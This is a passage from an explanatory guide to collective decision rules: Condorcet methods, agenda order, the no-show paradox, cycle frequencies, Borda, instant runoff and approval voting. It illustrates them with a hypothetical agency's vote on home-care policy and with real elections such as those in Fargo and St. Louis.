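A surprisingly gets 83%, though all the other rules choose B, because A is the only proposal that beats B. B beats C by 30 and A beats B by only 2, so each part of C in the lottery requires 15 parts of A to offset B's advantage over C. A's share therefore measures how much of A it takes to keep B from beating the lottery, rather than how much the voters like A.

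This can produce perverse results. Suppose one caseworker moves A up a place, from CBA to CAB. A now beats B by 4 instead of 2, so the lottery needs less of A to offset B, and A's probability falls from 83% to 79%. An agency would struggle to justify that to the caseworker, or to tell a recipient that her hours depend on a draw. Lotteries are easier to defend where a group makes the same kind of choice many times and the chances even out.

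### The order of votes

Many committees vote on two proposals, then put the winner against the next one, without ever drawing up a margin table. If there is a Condorcet winner on the list, it wins in any order as long as people vote for whichever of the two proposals they prefer. A wins the original home-care vote this way. In the cyclic version, the winner depends on the order.

| First vote | Survivor | Brought in last | Final winner |
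|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | C | C |
| B against C | B | A | A |
| C against A | C | B | B |

The proposal that comes in last always wins, because the only proposal that could beat it has already lost. A chair who knows the rankings can therefore get any of the three adopted, with a genuine majority behind every step. (Voters who look ahead can upset this plan; a later section covers strategic voting.)

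The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that the problem can be far worse when the proposals are points in a space of two or more dimensions rather than a short list. In the simplest version of his theorem, each voter has an ideal point and prefers proposals closer to it. Unless the ideal points balance around a centre, a chair can lead the group from any proposal to any other through a series of majority votes, each replacing the current proposal with a new one.

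Suppose three caseworkers are choosing a site for a shared office, and each wants it near home. One lives in the town centre, one 10 km to the east and one 10 km to the north. The table shows how many kilometres each would have to travel.

| Site (km east, km north) | Lives in the centre | Lives to the east | Lives to the north |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
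| (6, −5) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| (−5, −5) | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| (14, 14) | 19.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 |

Each site beats the one above it by two votes to one. After four votes the caseworkers have moved from a convenient site to one that all three like less. The chair could continue this way and take them as far out as he liked.

The theorem gives the chair power over the outcome only if he knows everyone's preferences, can keep introducing new proposals, and faces voters who never look past the current vote. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) therefore describe that power as hypothetical. They also mention a more favourable view of cycles, in which a minority that loses today isn't shut out for good because no majority is ever final. But people choosing between policies often care about several things at once, and the exact balance that would rule out such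 a sequence of votes is unlikely.

The agency can fix this fairly simply by closing the list of proposals before voting, collecting complete rankings, and counting every pair. None of the rules in the previous part depends on the order in which the pairs are counted, so the chair can then influence only which proposals are on the list.

### Turning up can make things worse

Condorcet rules have a defect that is harder to remove. Suppose the agency adds a fourth proposal, D, to use no AI system. The 100 voters rank A, B and C as they did in the cyclic version, and insert D as follows.

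| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 29 | B, C, D, A |
| 20 | C, D, B, A |
| 18 | A, B, D, C |
| 12 | A, D, B, C |
| 12 | A, D, C, B |
| 6 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | C, A, B, D |

Two more waiting applicants arrive just before the poll closes. Both rank the proposals A, B, D, C.

| Contest | Margin with 100 voters | Margin with 102 voters |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 30 | 32 |
| D over A | 10 | 8 |
| C over A | 4 | 2 |
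| C over D | 4 | 2 |
| A over B | 2 | 4 |
| B over D | 0 | 2 |

Without the two latecomers, B's worst defeat is by 2 and D's is by 4, so B wins under minimax. With them, B's worst defeat grows to 4 and D's shrinks to 2, so D wins. Both latecomers prefer B to D, so they get a worse result by voting than they would by abstaining. The winner also changes from B to D under Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle. Under Kemeny's rule, B wins in both cases.

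This is the no-show paradox. Kemeny's rule avoids it in this example, but not in all cases. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more proposals and enough voters, every rule that names a single winner and elects the Condorcet winner when there is one produces the paradox in some profile. With three proposals, minimax avoids it.

Nobody is likely to abstain on purpose, since the two applicants would have needed to know nearly everyone else's ranking to see that it would help them. The greater risk is embarrassment afterwards, if the agency publishes the ballots and a group works out that its members would have got a better result by not voting. The agency can check for this itself by removing some of the ballots that rank a particular loser above the winner and counting again to see whether that loser now wins. Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* describes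 this test.

A related defect appears when an agency consults people in several places. A rule satisfies reinforcement if a proposal that wins in each of two groups also wins when the groups vote together. Suppose the 100 voters in the three-proposal cycle belong to one office, where B wins. A second office has nine voters, of whom five rank BAC and four rank ABC. B wins there too, since a majority put it first. When the two offices vote together, A beats B by 55–54 and C by 57–52. A is now the Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet rule must select A even though B won in both offices.

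No Condorcet rule that only names winners can avoid this in all cases. Kemeny's rule comes closest, because if it gives two groups the same complete ranking, it also gives that ranking for their combined vote. In the example, Kemeny's rule ranks the proposals BCA in the first office and BAC in the second, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Instant-runoff voting also fails reinforcement, and McCune and Wilson (2025) connect this with a practical problem. Organisers can't find the winner by adding up precinct results, so they have to send the ballots to a central count, which can cause delays. Condorcet rules avoid this problem because each office can count its own pairs and report the margins for head office to add up. But head office can't infer the overall winner from the local winners.

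Rules that always elect the Condorcet winner when one exists are subject to the no-show paradox and the reinforcement failure, while rules that award points by rank, such as Borda, avoid both. But both failures require a cycle, either before or after the change in voters. If a Condorcet winner exists both with and without the latecomers, they can't have made the result worse for themselves by voting. Two groups with the same Condorcet winner will elect it together. So how much these defects matter depends largely on how often cycles occur.

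### How often cycles occur

A common starting point is to assume that every voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three proposals, a voter ranks A above both rivals, below both, or between them, each with probability 1/3. The margins of A over B and of A over C therefore have a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In a very large electorate these margins approximately follow a joint normal distribution, so both are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304. Any of the three proposals could be the winner, so the chance that one of them beats both others is three times that, about 91.2%, which leaves an 8.8% chance of a cycle. The chance that no proposal beats all the others rises to 17.5% with four proposals and about 45% with nine.

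Adding voters does not remove this problem, but agreement among them does. In *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) also consider voters whose rankings scatter around one common ranking. As the electorate grows, the probability that the top proposal in that ranking is the Condorcet winner approaches 1. In their paper on weak winners, McCune and Wilson describe the random model as a "worst-case" environment because it makes every contest extremely close.

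Public elections are nothing like the worst case, as the counts by Todd and Volić show.

| Votes | Number | With a Condorcet winner | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked elections | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 candidates, 70,794 voters |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 candidates, 5,125 voters |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 candidates, 48,475 voters |
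| Internet polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 options, 33 ballots (polls with a winner) |

Other counts of elections have had similar results. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) found no Condorcet winner in 13 of 1,171 ranked elections, most of them for several seats.

Most voters in national elections never fill in a ranked ballot, so Barbaro and Kurella inferred rankings from surveys of 253 elections in 59 countries, in which about 424,000 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election. To check whether it was an accident of sampling, they drew 10,000 new samples from the survey's respondents, and about three quarters of these had no cycle. The cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections,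 none of the 10,000 new samples had a cycle. From earlier research, they could identify only two national elections that probably had one, in Denmark in 1994 and in the United States in 2016.

They also cite a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis, who found that in most of them no party strictly beat all the others, but that every election had at least one unbeaten party. The apparent contradiction comes from ties, because an unbeaten party may have drawn some of its contests but can't be part of a cycle.

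The low rates probably reflect what people vote about in these elections. The University of Chicago Center for Effective Government reports in a primer on Condorcet voting that voters' preferences in partisan elections mostly fit a line from left to right, and preferences that fit one line don't produce cycles. The center concludes that a rule for settling cycles would rarely be needed. The evidence supports that conclusion for partisan elections.

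The results were different for the internet polls, which come from a free online service that anyone can use to run a ranked vote. More than a quarter of them, 5,884 in all, had no Condorcet winner. These polls are the most relevant to an agency, because a stakeholder panel has dozens of members rather than thousands and its proposals may have nothing to do with left and right.

Not all of these are cycles. Todd and Volić require a Condorcet winner to beat every other option, so a poll in which the two leading options tie 16–16 also counts as having no winner. Such ties are common in small groups with an even number of voters. If people rank three proposals at random, there is no Condorcet winner 6% of the time with three voters and 56% of the time with four. The effect shrinks slowly as groups grow. On the same assumptions, there is no Condorcet winner in 8–9% of cases with 33 voters and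 about 28% with 32, and ties account for almost all of the difference.

If about half of the polls had an even number of ballots, ties at this size could account for roughly 10 of the 26 percentage points. Many polls must be smaller than the average, which would make ties more common, but real voters agree more than random ones, which would make ties rarer. Todd and Volić's figures don't separate ties from cycles, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

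The length of the list must explain some of the rest. Nine options give 36 contests and many more possible cycles than three do. Small groups also produce cycles by chance. If 55% of a large population prefer X to Y, a random group of 33 people from it will have a majority for Y more than a quarter of the time. One reversed contest can be enough to create a cycle that doesn't exist in the population. But 26% is well below the 45% or more that random rankings of nine options would give, so even in these polls, people's preferences seem to have quite a lot in common.

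An agency with a panel of 30 and nine proposals should therefore expect to find no Condorcet winner perhaps one time in four. The risk should be lower with three proposals, and no pairwise contest can be tied if the panel has an odd number of members who all rank every proposal. The agency should publish its rule for cycles and its tie-break before anyone votes, because afterwards people can tell which proposal each rule would favor.

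The largest comparison of rules on real ballots suggests that the choice of rule matters less in public elections than the theory implies. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy analysed about 4,000 ranked elections, roughly half of them political contests in the United States, Australia and Scotland, and added millions of simulated elections based on survey data. Instant-runoff voting and Condorcet rules chose the same winner in the vast majority of the real elections. The researchers thought Condorcet rules might be slightly better in the simulations, but still preferred instant runoff for practical reasons. However, most of the political contests were of a kind that nearly always has a Condorcet winner, so an agency can infer much less from this agreement about a panel of 30 people with nine proposals.

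## Counting by rank: Borda points and successive elimination

Two other common rules, the Borda count and instant-runoff voting, use the same rankings as the Condorcet rules but don't test whether any proposal wins every pairwise contest.

Under Borda with three proposals, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place nothing.

| Proposal | First places | Second places | Borda score | Votes in its two contests | Average support |
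|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 0 | 102 | 51 + 51 | 0.51 |
| B | 29 | 56 | 114 | 49 + 65 | 0.57 |
| C | 20 | 44 | 84 | 49 + 35 | 0.42 |

The fourth and fifth columns have the same totals because a voter who ranks B above C gives B one Borda point and one vote in its contest with C. A proposal's Borda score is therefore the total number of votes it gets in its head-to-head contests. Dividing B's 114 by 100 voters and two contests gives its average support, 0.57. Halpern and colleagues define the score this way, as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the proposal to a randomly drawn alternative. An agency with 24 proposals could therefore estimate the scores by asking each person about a few random pairs.

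It also explains why B wins. A Condorcet rule counts each of A's 51–49 victories as a full win, while Borda counts them as barely better than ties. B's 65–35 win over C more than makes up for its narrow loss to A.

Under Borda, a proposal can lose despite a much larger majority than A's. With three proposals, the first choice of almost two thirds of the voters can lose, and with more proposals, even larger majorities can lose. Suppose 95 of 100 voters rank X first and Y second out of 24 proposals, and the other five rank Y first and X last. X gets 95 × 23 = 2,185 points and Y gets 95 × 22 + 5 × 23 = 2,205, so Y wins. An organisation whose members expect a majority's first choice to win should warn them before using Borda.

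### The case for Borda

Borda never elects a proposal that loses every pairwise vote. The two sides' shares in each contest add up to 1, so the average support across all proposals is always 0.5. A proposal that loses every contest is below that average and can't come first. Plurality voting can elect such a proposal. If 40 of 100 voters rank A first, and the other 60 rank it last and split their first places equally between B and C, A wins.

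Peyton Young gave a more general argument for Borda in 1974. It relies on reinforcement, the condition from the previous section that a proposal which wins in each of two groups also wins when they vote together. Young proved that Borda is the only rule that meets this condition and three others:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all proposals alike.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins.
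- Cancellation: if every pairwise contest is a tie, all the proposals tie.

Reinforcement, combined with equal treatment of voters and proposals, leaves essentially only rules that award fixed points for each place. Cancellation then determines the points. Let a first place be worth 1, a last place 0 and a second place s, and suppose that one voter ranks ABC and another CBA. Every pairwise contest is a 1–1 tie, so cancellation requires all three proposals to tie. A and C have 1 point each and B has 2s, so s must be ½. Faithfulness rules out reversing the points so that a last place earns the most.

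Nitzan and Rubinstein, in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, derive the same rule from similar conditions without assuming that each voter's preferences are transitive, so their result also applies to voters who answer pairwise questions inconsistently.

A supporter of Condorcet rules can reject reinforcement, since those rules violate it, but Donald Saari argues that this is a mistake. Suppose nine more people vote in the home-care case, three for each of the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC. They give every proposal three first places, three second places and three last places, so they seem to have no collective view. Their votes add 9 points to each Borda score, and B still wins under Borda. But B now beats A head to head by 55–54, so the Condorcet winner changes from A to B.

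The obvious reply is that they aren't neutral between A and B, because six of the nine prefer B. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, calls Saari's defence of Borda arguably the most vigorous and systematic yet, but rejects its conclusion. The central disagreement is whether a preference for B over A should count the same wherever the voter ranks C.

### Maskin's weaker independence condition

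Under Arrow's independence condition, the collective order of A and B may depend only on how each voter ranks A against B. The economist Eric Maskin thinks this is too strict. In *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, Maskin (2025) also lets the order depend on how many proposals each voter ranks between A and B.

In the home-care case, 36 of the 51 voters who prefer A to B rank B directly below A, and the other 15 put C in between. The steps from A down to B total 36 + 2 × 15 = 66. Of the 49 who prefer B to A, 20 rank A directly below B and 29 put C in between, so the steps from B down to A total 20 + 2 × 29 = 78. The difference of 12 is B's lead over A in Borda points.

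Maskin's reason for counting steps is that they give information about how strongly a voter prefers one proposal to another. Suppose the three proposals are worth 10, 6 and 0 to a voter, but an outsider doesn't know which proposal has which value. The gap between A and B is 10 if she ranks them first and third, 4 if first and second, and 6 if second and third. Whatever the three values are, the gap is widest when C lies in between. So an outsider who starts with no reason to treat the proposals differently should expect a stronger preference for A over B from someone who ranks them ACB than from someone who ranks them ABC.

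Maskin proves that Borda is the only rule that ranks the proposals for every profile and meets this modified condition and five others. Three are versions of May's anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. The fourth is continuity, which means a gradual shift in opinion can't move the result from A ahead to B ahead without passing through a tie. The fifth, a weak form of reinforcement, requires that if several groups each arrive at the same complete ranking, without ties, the top proposal also comes first when they vote together.

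The core of the proof needs only three equal groups, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. By symmetry, the three proposals must tie. Two of the groups put A one step above B, and the third puts B two steps above A. Since only the order and the number of steps may matter, two one-step preferences must balance one two-step preference, as they do with Borda points.

Maskin's argument seems more likely than Young's to persuade someone who is undecided. Reinforcement excludes Condorcet rules and instant-runoff voting from the start, but Maskin's weaker version doesn't, since Kemeny's rule and instant-runoff voting both satisfy it. As Maskin points out, nearly every familiar rule meets his other conditions, so the modified independence condition is what singles out Borda. Someone who doesn't think steps in a ranking should count as evidence of strength of preference can reject that condition and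 therefore the conclusion.

The proof assumes a continuum of voters, in which no individual makes any difference. This describes a panel of 30 poorly, but later work partly addresses the problem. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to a finite number of voters by requiring that a small change in preferences not have too large an effect. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a finite version for more than three candidates. With only three, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, finds other rules that meet the modified independence condition, and Maskin needs the weak form of reinforcement to exclude one of them. Maskin also leaves open whether the theorem holds for rules that only name a winner, which is all the agency needs.

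### The Borda compromise

Another way to judge Borda is by how often it elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. *Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections* (Vandercruyssen, 1999) found in simulations that it did so about 85% of the time.

*The Condorcet Efficiency of Voting Rules with Mutually Coherent Voter Preferences* (2011) used the same standard to compare five simple rules, all of which can miss the Condorcet winner: Borda, plurality, negative plurality (the fewest last places wins), and two rules that first eliminate one candidate by plurality or negative plurality. It calculated how well each rule did as voters' preferences became more orderly, for example closer to single-peaked. It recommended a "Borda Compromise", meaning that anyone choosing among these five rules should prefer Borda. With three candidates, elimination by plurality is the same as instant-runoff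 voting, so the recommendation covers that too.

Researchers have since tested this on surveys in which people rated politicians. They turned the ratings into rankings and left out anyone who gave two of the three candidates the same rating. American surveys from 1970 to 2008 provided 1,078 three-candidate contests, averaging 845 voters each. German surveys from 1977 to 2008 provided 82,919, averaging 497 voters each. Both data sets gave the compromise considerable support, as did the theoretical calculations.

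The German figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the contests are all the possible trios of politicians from only 49 sets of surveys, and many contests share the same respondents. The recommendation is also conditional, since someone who cares only about electing Condorcet winners can use a Condorcet rule, which always elects one if one exists. The results matter more to an agency that has already ruled out Condorcet rules, perhaps because of the no-show paradox or reinforcement failures, and wants to know what it would lose by using Borda instead.

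### What the points depend on

B has more first places than C and fewer last places, so C can't win the home-care vote under any points system in which a higher place is never worth less than a lower one. Yet B beats A under Borda only because C is on the list. Maskin replies that voters' opinions of C show how much they care about A and B. He adds that his condition still rules out spoilers in the usual sense of candidates who take first places from a similar rival.

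But the condition doesn't rule out the clone problem from the section on drawing up the list, in which a copy of A placed just below it made A win. The copy added a step between A and B on 51 ballots but gave no new evidence of how strongly those people preferred A. Maskin's inference assumes that nothing distinguishes the proposals in advance, and he defends this by supposing that society chooses its rule long before it knows what will be on the list. This is reasonable as long as people don't write proposals with the rule in mind. But if the agency already has evidence that applicants care a great deal about the difference between A and B, it shouldn't assume that their preference is weak just because they rank C last.

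The equal spacing of the points may seem arbitrary too. With a first place worth 1 and a last place worth 0, B beats A only if a second place is worth more than about 0.39. Nauru elects its parliament with a version of Borda in which places are worth 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. On that scale, A would win the home-care vote with about 67 points to B's 62. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) describes an award ballot for ten players that gives 14 points for first place, 9 for second, 8 for third, and so on down to 1.

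Defenders can answer that Young and Maskin both derived equal steps from conditions that don't involve points. This is a good reason to prefer equal spacing when only rankings are available. It doesn't show that the gaps in voters' real preferences are equal, and Maskin acknowledges that the Borda count implies a particular comparison between people. Under the count, one person who ranks A two places above B exactly cancels two people who rank B one place above A. An agency can at least report how much the points for second place could change before the winner changed.

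Another criticism is that Borda favours inoffensive proposals. Suppose someone adds E, which says only that the agency will use the AI system "where appropriate". Nobody strongly objects to this, so all 100 voters rank it second. With four proposals, E gets 200 points, A 153, B 143 and C 104. E wins without any first-place votes, although 51 voters prefer A to it.

Halpern and colleagues describe the same tendency in AI training, where a common way of fitting reward models to human comparisons behaves much like Borda (a later section explains why). A response that most people find acceptable can outscore one that some love and others hate. They note the classic criticism that this rewards blandness, but also that the winner may be a compromise that no group strongly objects to. Both descriptions could fit E. If E would satisfy everyone fairly well, it may be the best settlement available.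 If people accept it only because each group imagines a different policy, the vote has postponed the dispute. The agency can avoid this by requiring every proposal to state who decides an applicant's hours and on what grounds.

### Instant-runoff voting

Instant-runoff voting starts by counting first places. If one proposal has more than half, it wins. Otherwise the proposal with the fewest drops out, and each of its ballots transfers to the next remaining choice on that ballot. This continues until one proposal has a majority of the ballots that remain.

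In the original home-care vote, A wins at once with 51 first places. In the cyclic version from the previous section, where three of the budget staff switched from ACB to CAB, the count takes two rounds.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48 | 29 | 23 |
| Second | 51 | 49 | eliminated |

C is eliminated first. Three of its ballots, from the budget staff, move to A, and the 20 from the caseworkers move to B. A then beats B 51–49. All five Condorcet rules for settling cycles chose B, as does Borda, with 114 points to A's 99 and C's 87. The count never compares A with C, although 52 of the 100 voters prefer C to A.

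Eliminating the proposal with the fewest first-place votes can remove one that would beat every other proposal head to head. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) gives an example in which A has 180 first-place votes, B has 170 and C has 130. C is eliminated, and B then beats A by 240–230. But C would have beaten A by 250–220 and B by 260–230, and it also has the most Borda points. The ten ballots that name only C drop out after the first round, and their number equals B's final margin over A.

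Political scientists call this a centre squeeze when the eliminated candidate stands between two rivals on the political spectrum. One of the cases that Todd and Volić examine is the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. The Progressive incumbent, Bob Kiss, won under instant runoff, although the Democrat, Andy Montroll, would have beaten each of the other candidates head to head.

Instant-runoff voting can also penalize a proposal for gaining support. Suppose 39 voters rank ABC, 35 rank BCA and 26 rank CAB. C is eliminated first, and A beats B 65–35. Now suppose ten of the BCA voters move A to the top of their ballots, making them ABC. B drops to 25 first places and is eliminated instead of C, and C then beats A 51–49. This can't happen under Borda, because moving a proposal up a ballot never lowers its own score or raises a rival's.

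Like Borda, instant runoff never elects a proposal that loses every pairwise vote (leaving aside ties), because the winner has to beat someone in the last round. It also elects any proposal that a majority ranks first, which Borda may not do. But it can elect the proposal with the fewest Borda points. To measure how often this happens, McCune and Wilson reduced each of their real elections to the last three candidates and filled in the incomplete rankings in the same proportions as the complete ones. The winner had the lowest Borda score in 1 of 325 Australian elections, 17 of 1,128 Scottish ones and 1 of 401 American ones. In simulations, the rate reached 12% when voters were sharply divided on two separate issues.

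An agency can therefore use instant runoff with little risk of choosing a widely unpopular proposal, unless its stakeholders are badly polarized. Instant runoff is also much harder to influence by adding copies of a proposal than Borda is. It is less suitable for finding a compromise, because a proposal that everyone ranks second is eliminated in the first round.

### When to use Borda

Borda is the better choice for finding a compromise if voters rank the proposals sincerely. Borda reportedly said that his method was only for honest people. Voters can take points away from a strong rival by ranking it last, and a later section considers how easily groups can exploit this. Sincere voting is more likely when people have little at stake or don't know how others will vote, so it is less likely among applicants and recipients who have spent months arguing about care hours.

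Someone who gains nothing from adding near-copies or vague alternatives also has to finalize the list before voting. Participants should agree in advance that they prefer a proposal with broad support to one that a narrow majority ranks first. If the home-care agency can meet these conditions, B is a reasonable choice, and the 51 people who wanted A will at least have accepted beforehand that a majority's favourite could lose.

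## Counting approvals, for one proposal or for several

In the home-care case, C won under approval voting, with 64 approvals to A's 51 and B's 29, although it loses to both head to head.

As noted in the first section, this result is fragile. If the 36 waiting applicants also approved B, B would win with 65 approvals. If only 35 of them did, B and C would tie on 64.

### Where voters draw the line

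A voter who ranks three proposals can approve her first choice only or her first two. Theorists call both ballots sincere because neither approves a proposal while leaving out one she likes better. Approving all three or none would not affect the result, because it leaves the gaps between the totals unchanged. If each of the four groups votes as a bloc and casts one of the first two ballots, there are 16 possible combinations.

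| What the groups approve | Combinations | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| The applicants approve B as well as A | 8 | B |
| The applicants approve only A, and the budget staff and recipients both approve C as their second choice | 2 | C |
| The applicants approve only A, and at least one of those two groups leaves C out | 6 | A |

If members of the same group can set different cutoffs for approval, the three totals can come out in any order. For example, if 31 of the applicants approve B, then C gets 64 approvals, B gets 60 and A gets 51.

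Donald Saari, the defender of Borda, and Jill Van Newenhizen argued in 1988 that this is a serious defect, because if the same preferences can produce almost any result, we can learn little about the preferences from the result. Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn, who had developed much of the theory of approval voting, saw this flexibility as an advantage. Applicants can use an approval ballot to show whether they would accept B, and Brams and Fishburn thought the outcome should respond to that.

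For *In Silico Voting Experiments*, Laslier (2010) wanted to simulate sincere voters under several rules. Each voter's ranking determined which ballot to cast under plurality, Borda and Copeland, but not under approval. He therefore had his simulated approval voters react to announced scores, a form of strategic voting that a later section covers.

Brams and Fishburn are right that the line can carry information, and an agency looking for a settlement people will tolerate needs that information, but it has to know what a mark means. An applicant who leaves B blank may be unable to accept a caseworker's decision, or she may just like A better. If the form says only "mark the proposals you approve", some people will mark every proposal they can accept and others only those they like best, which makes Saari and Van Newenhizen's objection hard to answer. A more specific instruction would help,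 such as "mark every proposal that you would accept without lodging an objection". The agency could also ask people to rank the proposals and draw a line across the ranking, then report how many would have to move their line to change the winner. On the original ballots, C loses to A if 14 of the people who marked C as their second choice leave it blank.

### When voters see only two levels

The case for approval voting is much stronger if voters have dichotomous preferences, meaning that each voter divides the proposals into acceptable and unacceptable ones and has no preference within either group. Brams and Fishburn showed that a voter can then do no better than approve exactly the acceptable proposals, and that the winner is a Condorcet winner, apart from ties.

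The first result holds because adding a mark to an acceptable proposal can change the outcome only by helping that proposal win, which the voter welcomes. Removing a mark from an unacceptable proposal can only take a win away from it. Correcting any ballot towards the honest one therefore never hurts the voter. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to rules that must work for every possible profile of rankings.

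For the second result, we assume for now that the marks record everything people care about. On the original ballots, the 15 budget staff approve both C and A, so they have no preference between them. Of the rest, 49 approve C but not A, and 36 approve A but not C. C therefore wins the head-to-head vote by 13, the same as its lead in approvals, 64 to 51. The two margins always match, because anyone who approves both proposals, or neither, adds nothing to either margin. The proposal with the most approvals therefore can't lose a head-to-head vote. There can be no cycle either, because if A has more approvals than B, and B has more than C, then C can't have more than A.

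The budget staff prefer A to C, but their ballots don't record this preference. Adding their 15 votes to A's side turns A's 36–49 defeat into a 51–49 win. Approval voting therefore elects C even though a majority prefers A.

Honest voting is no longer clearly best either. If the budget staff approve only A, C drops to 49 and A wins with 51, which they prefer. That ballot doesn't misstate their views, since it also fits their ranking. But whether it is their better choice depends on how everyone else votes. If the applicants approve B, the budget staff can stop B from winning only by helping C. Even with all 15 of their approvals, C falls one short, so they would also need one more person to approve C or one applicant to leave B blank.

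Two levels, approve or not, can fairly describe people's views of a meeting time, or of a supplier that either meets the specification or doesn't. They fit proposals about care hours less well, because a recipient who could tolerate two proposals may still care a great deal which one the agency adopts.

### Approval voting in public elections

Researchers have tested approval ballots alongside French presidential elections since 2002 by inviting people who had just voted to fill in an unofficial ballot. Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten ran the first test, in which about 2,600 people in two towns approved around three of the 16 candidates each. In a similar test in 2007, the centrist François Bayrou came first, but he finished third in the official first round. The tests show that ordinary voters can use approval ballots and that these ballots can favour a different kind of candidate. They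 are weaker evidence about who would have won nationally, because the participants were volunteers from a few places and their ballots didn't count.

Two American cities have used approval voting in binding elections. Voters in Fargo, North Dakota, adopted it in 2018 with more than 63% of the vote. According to MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026), the campaign began after two city commissioners won in 2016 with 15% and 16%. Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo's unusual voting system* (2025) reports that the two winners in 2024 had the support of 46% and 44.5% of voters.

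Much of the increase is automatic, because letting people mark more candidates raises most candidates' percentages even if nobody's opinion of them has improved. In 2022, when 15 candidates competed for two seats, the average ballot had 2.90 marks, according to *Fargo's Second Approval Voting Election Runs Smoothly*, an article by the advocacy group Center for Election Science. The old rules allowed two. If the 2016 figures are shares of all votes cast rather than of voters, the two sets are even less comparable.

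Ben Koppelman, the state legislator who led the campaign against Fargo's system, complained that it elected "vanilla" candidates who avoid hard positions. The previous section described a similar criticism of Borda, that it rewards proposals nobody strongly dislikes. Approval voting rewards being acceptable to many people, so the dispute is partly about what a city commissioner's role should be. Koppelman also argued that people across the state should vote under the same rules. The legislature passed a ban in 2023, but the governor vetoed it. His successor signed a second ban in April 2025, which voids any conflicting city ordinance, according to the provision quoted in Ballotpedia's *Approval voting*. Fargo returned to plurality voting in June 2026, with five candidates for mayor. An election specialist told MPR News that such a crowded race carried a real risk of electing someone with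 little support.

St. Louis, Missouri, still uses approval voting, which its voters adopted in 2020 for nonpartisan primaries. The top two candidates then meet in a runoff. In the March 2025 primary for mayor, 68% of the 34,945 voters approved Cara Spencer, 33% Tishaura Jones, 25% Michael Butler and 14% Andrew Jones. Spencer then won the runoff with 64.1%, as Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri (2025)* records.

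Most people marked the new ballot as if they could still choose only one candidate. approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025), an analysis of the ballot records, found that 67.2% of voters approved only one candidate and that voters approved 1.4 on average. In the three-way primary for comptroller on the same day, the average was 1.2. Some of the people who approved only one candidate may have found no other acceptable. Others may have worried that a second mark would hurt their favourite, and nobody can distinguish the two groups using the ballots alone.

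About 14,600 people approved only Spencer. If a fifth of them had also approved Butler, he would have overtaken Tishaura Jones and taken her place in the runoff.

The runoff is a useful safeguard because the winner has to beat another proposal head to head. In the home-care case, C and A would advance on the original approvals, and A would win 51–49. But the result still depends on where voters draw the line for approval. If the applicants also approved B, B and C would advance instead, and B would win.

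In November 2024, Missouri voters restricted approval voting by passing a constitutional amendment that generally limits each person to one vote for each office to be filled. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 78* (2024), which contains the text, exempts nonpartisan municipal elections in any city that already had an ordinance allowing more. St. Louis can therefore keep using approval voting, but no other Missouri city can adopt it without another amendment. The City of St. Louis' *Ordinance 72106* (2026), approved in March 2026, submits to the city's voters a proposal to use the same top-two system in special elections for aldermen.

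### Choosing several proposals

So far the agency has been looking for one winner. Suppose it also has €100,000 to improve its service and receives seven proposals that cost €25,000 each, so it can fund four. The same 100 people mark each proposal they approve of.

| Proposal | Who approves it | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Online application | Applicants and budget staff | 51 |
| Shorter form | Applicants and budget staff | 51 |
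| Evening phone line | Applicants and budget staff | 51 |
| Progress tracker | Applicants and budget staff | 51 |
| Home visit before any cut in hours | Recipients and caseworkers | 49 |
| Emergency cover for sick carers | Recipients | 29 |
| Training on complex cases | Caseworkers | 20 |

The obvious method is to fund the four proposals with the most approvals. The applicants and budget staff then get everything they asked for, and the other 49 people get nothing. Under this method, a bare majority that votes alike can fill every place on the list, however long it is.

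Haris Aziz and colleagues proposed a minimum standard, called justified representation, that excludes such results. With n voters and k places, n/k voters, here 25, are enough to claim one place. If 25 or more people all approve the same proposal, at least one of them must approve a winning proposal. The 49 recipients and caseworkers all approve the home visits, so choosing the four most-approved proposals fails the test.

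This condition is easy to meet. Funding emergency cover and three of the application proposals would satisfy it, since only the 20 caseworkers would get nothing they approved. A stronger version, extended justified representation, also protects larger groups. If a group is large enough for two places and its members agree on at least two proposals, at least one member must approve two winners. The same applies for three or more places. Both of the rules below meet the stronger version.

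### Proportional approval voting

The Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed this rule in the 1890s. Each voter gives a package of proposals 1 point for the first proposal in it that they approve, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and ¼ for the fourth. The package with the most points wins.

| Package | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total |
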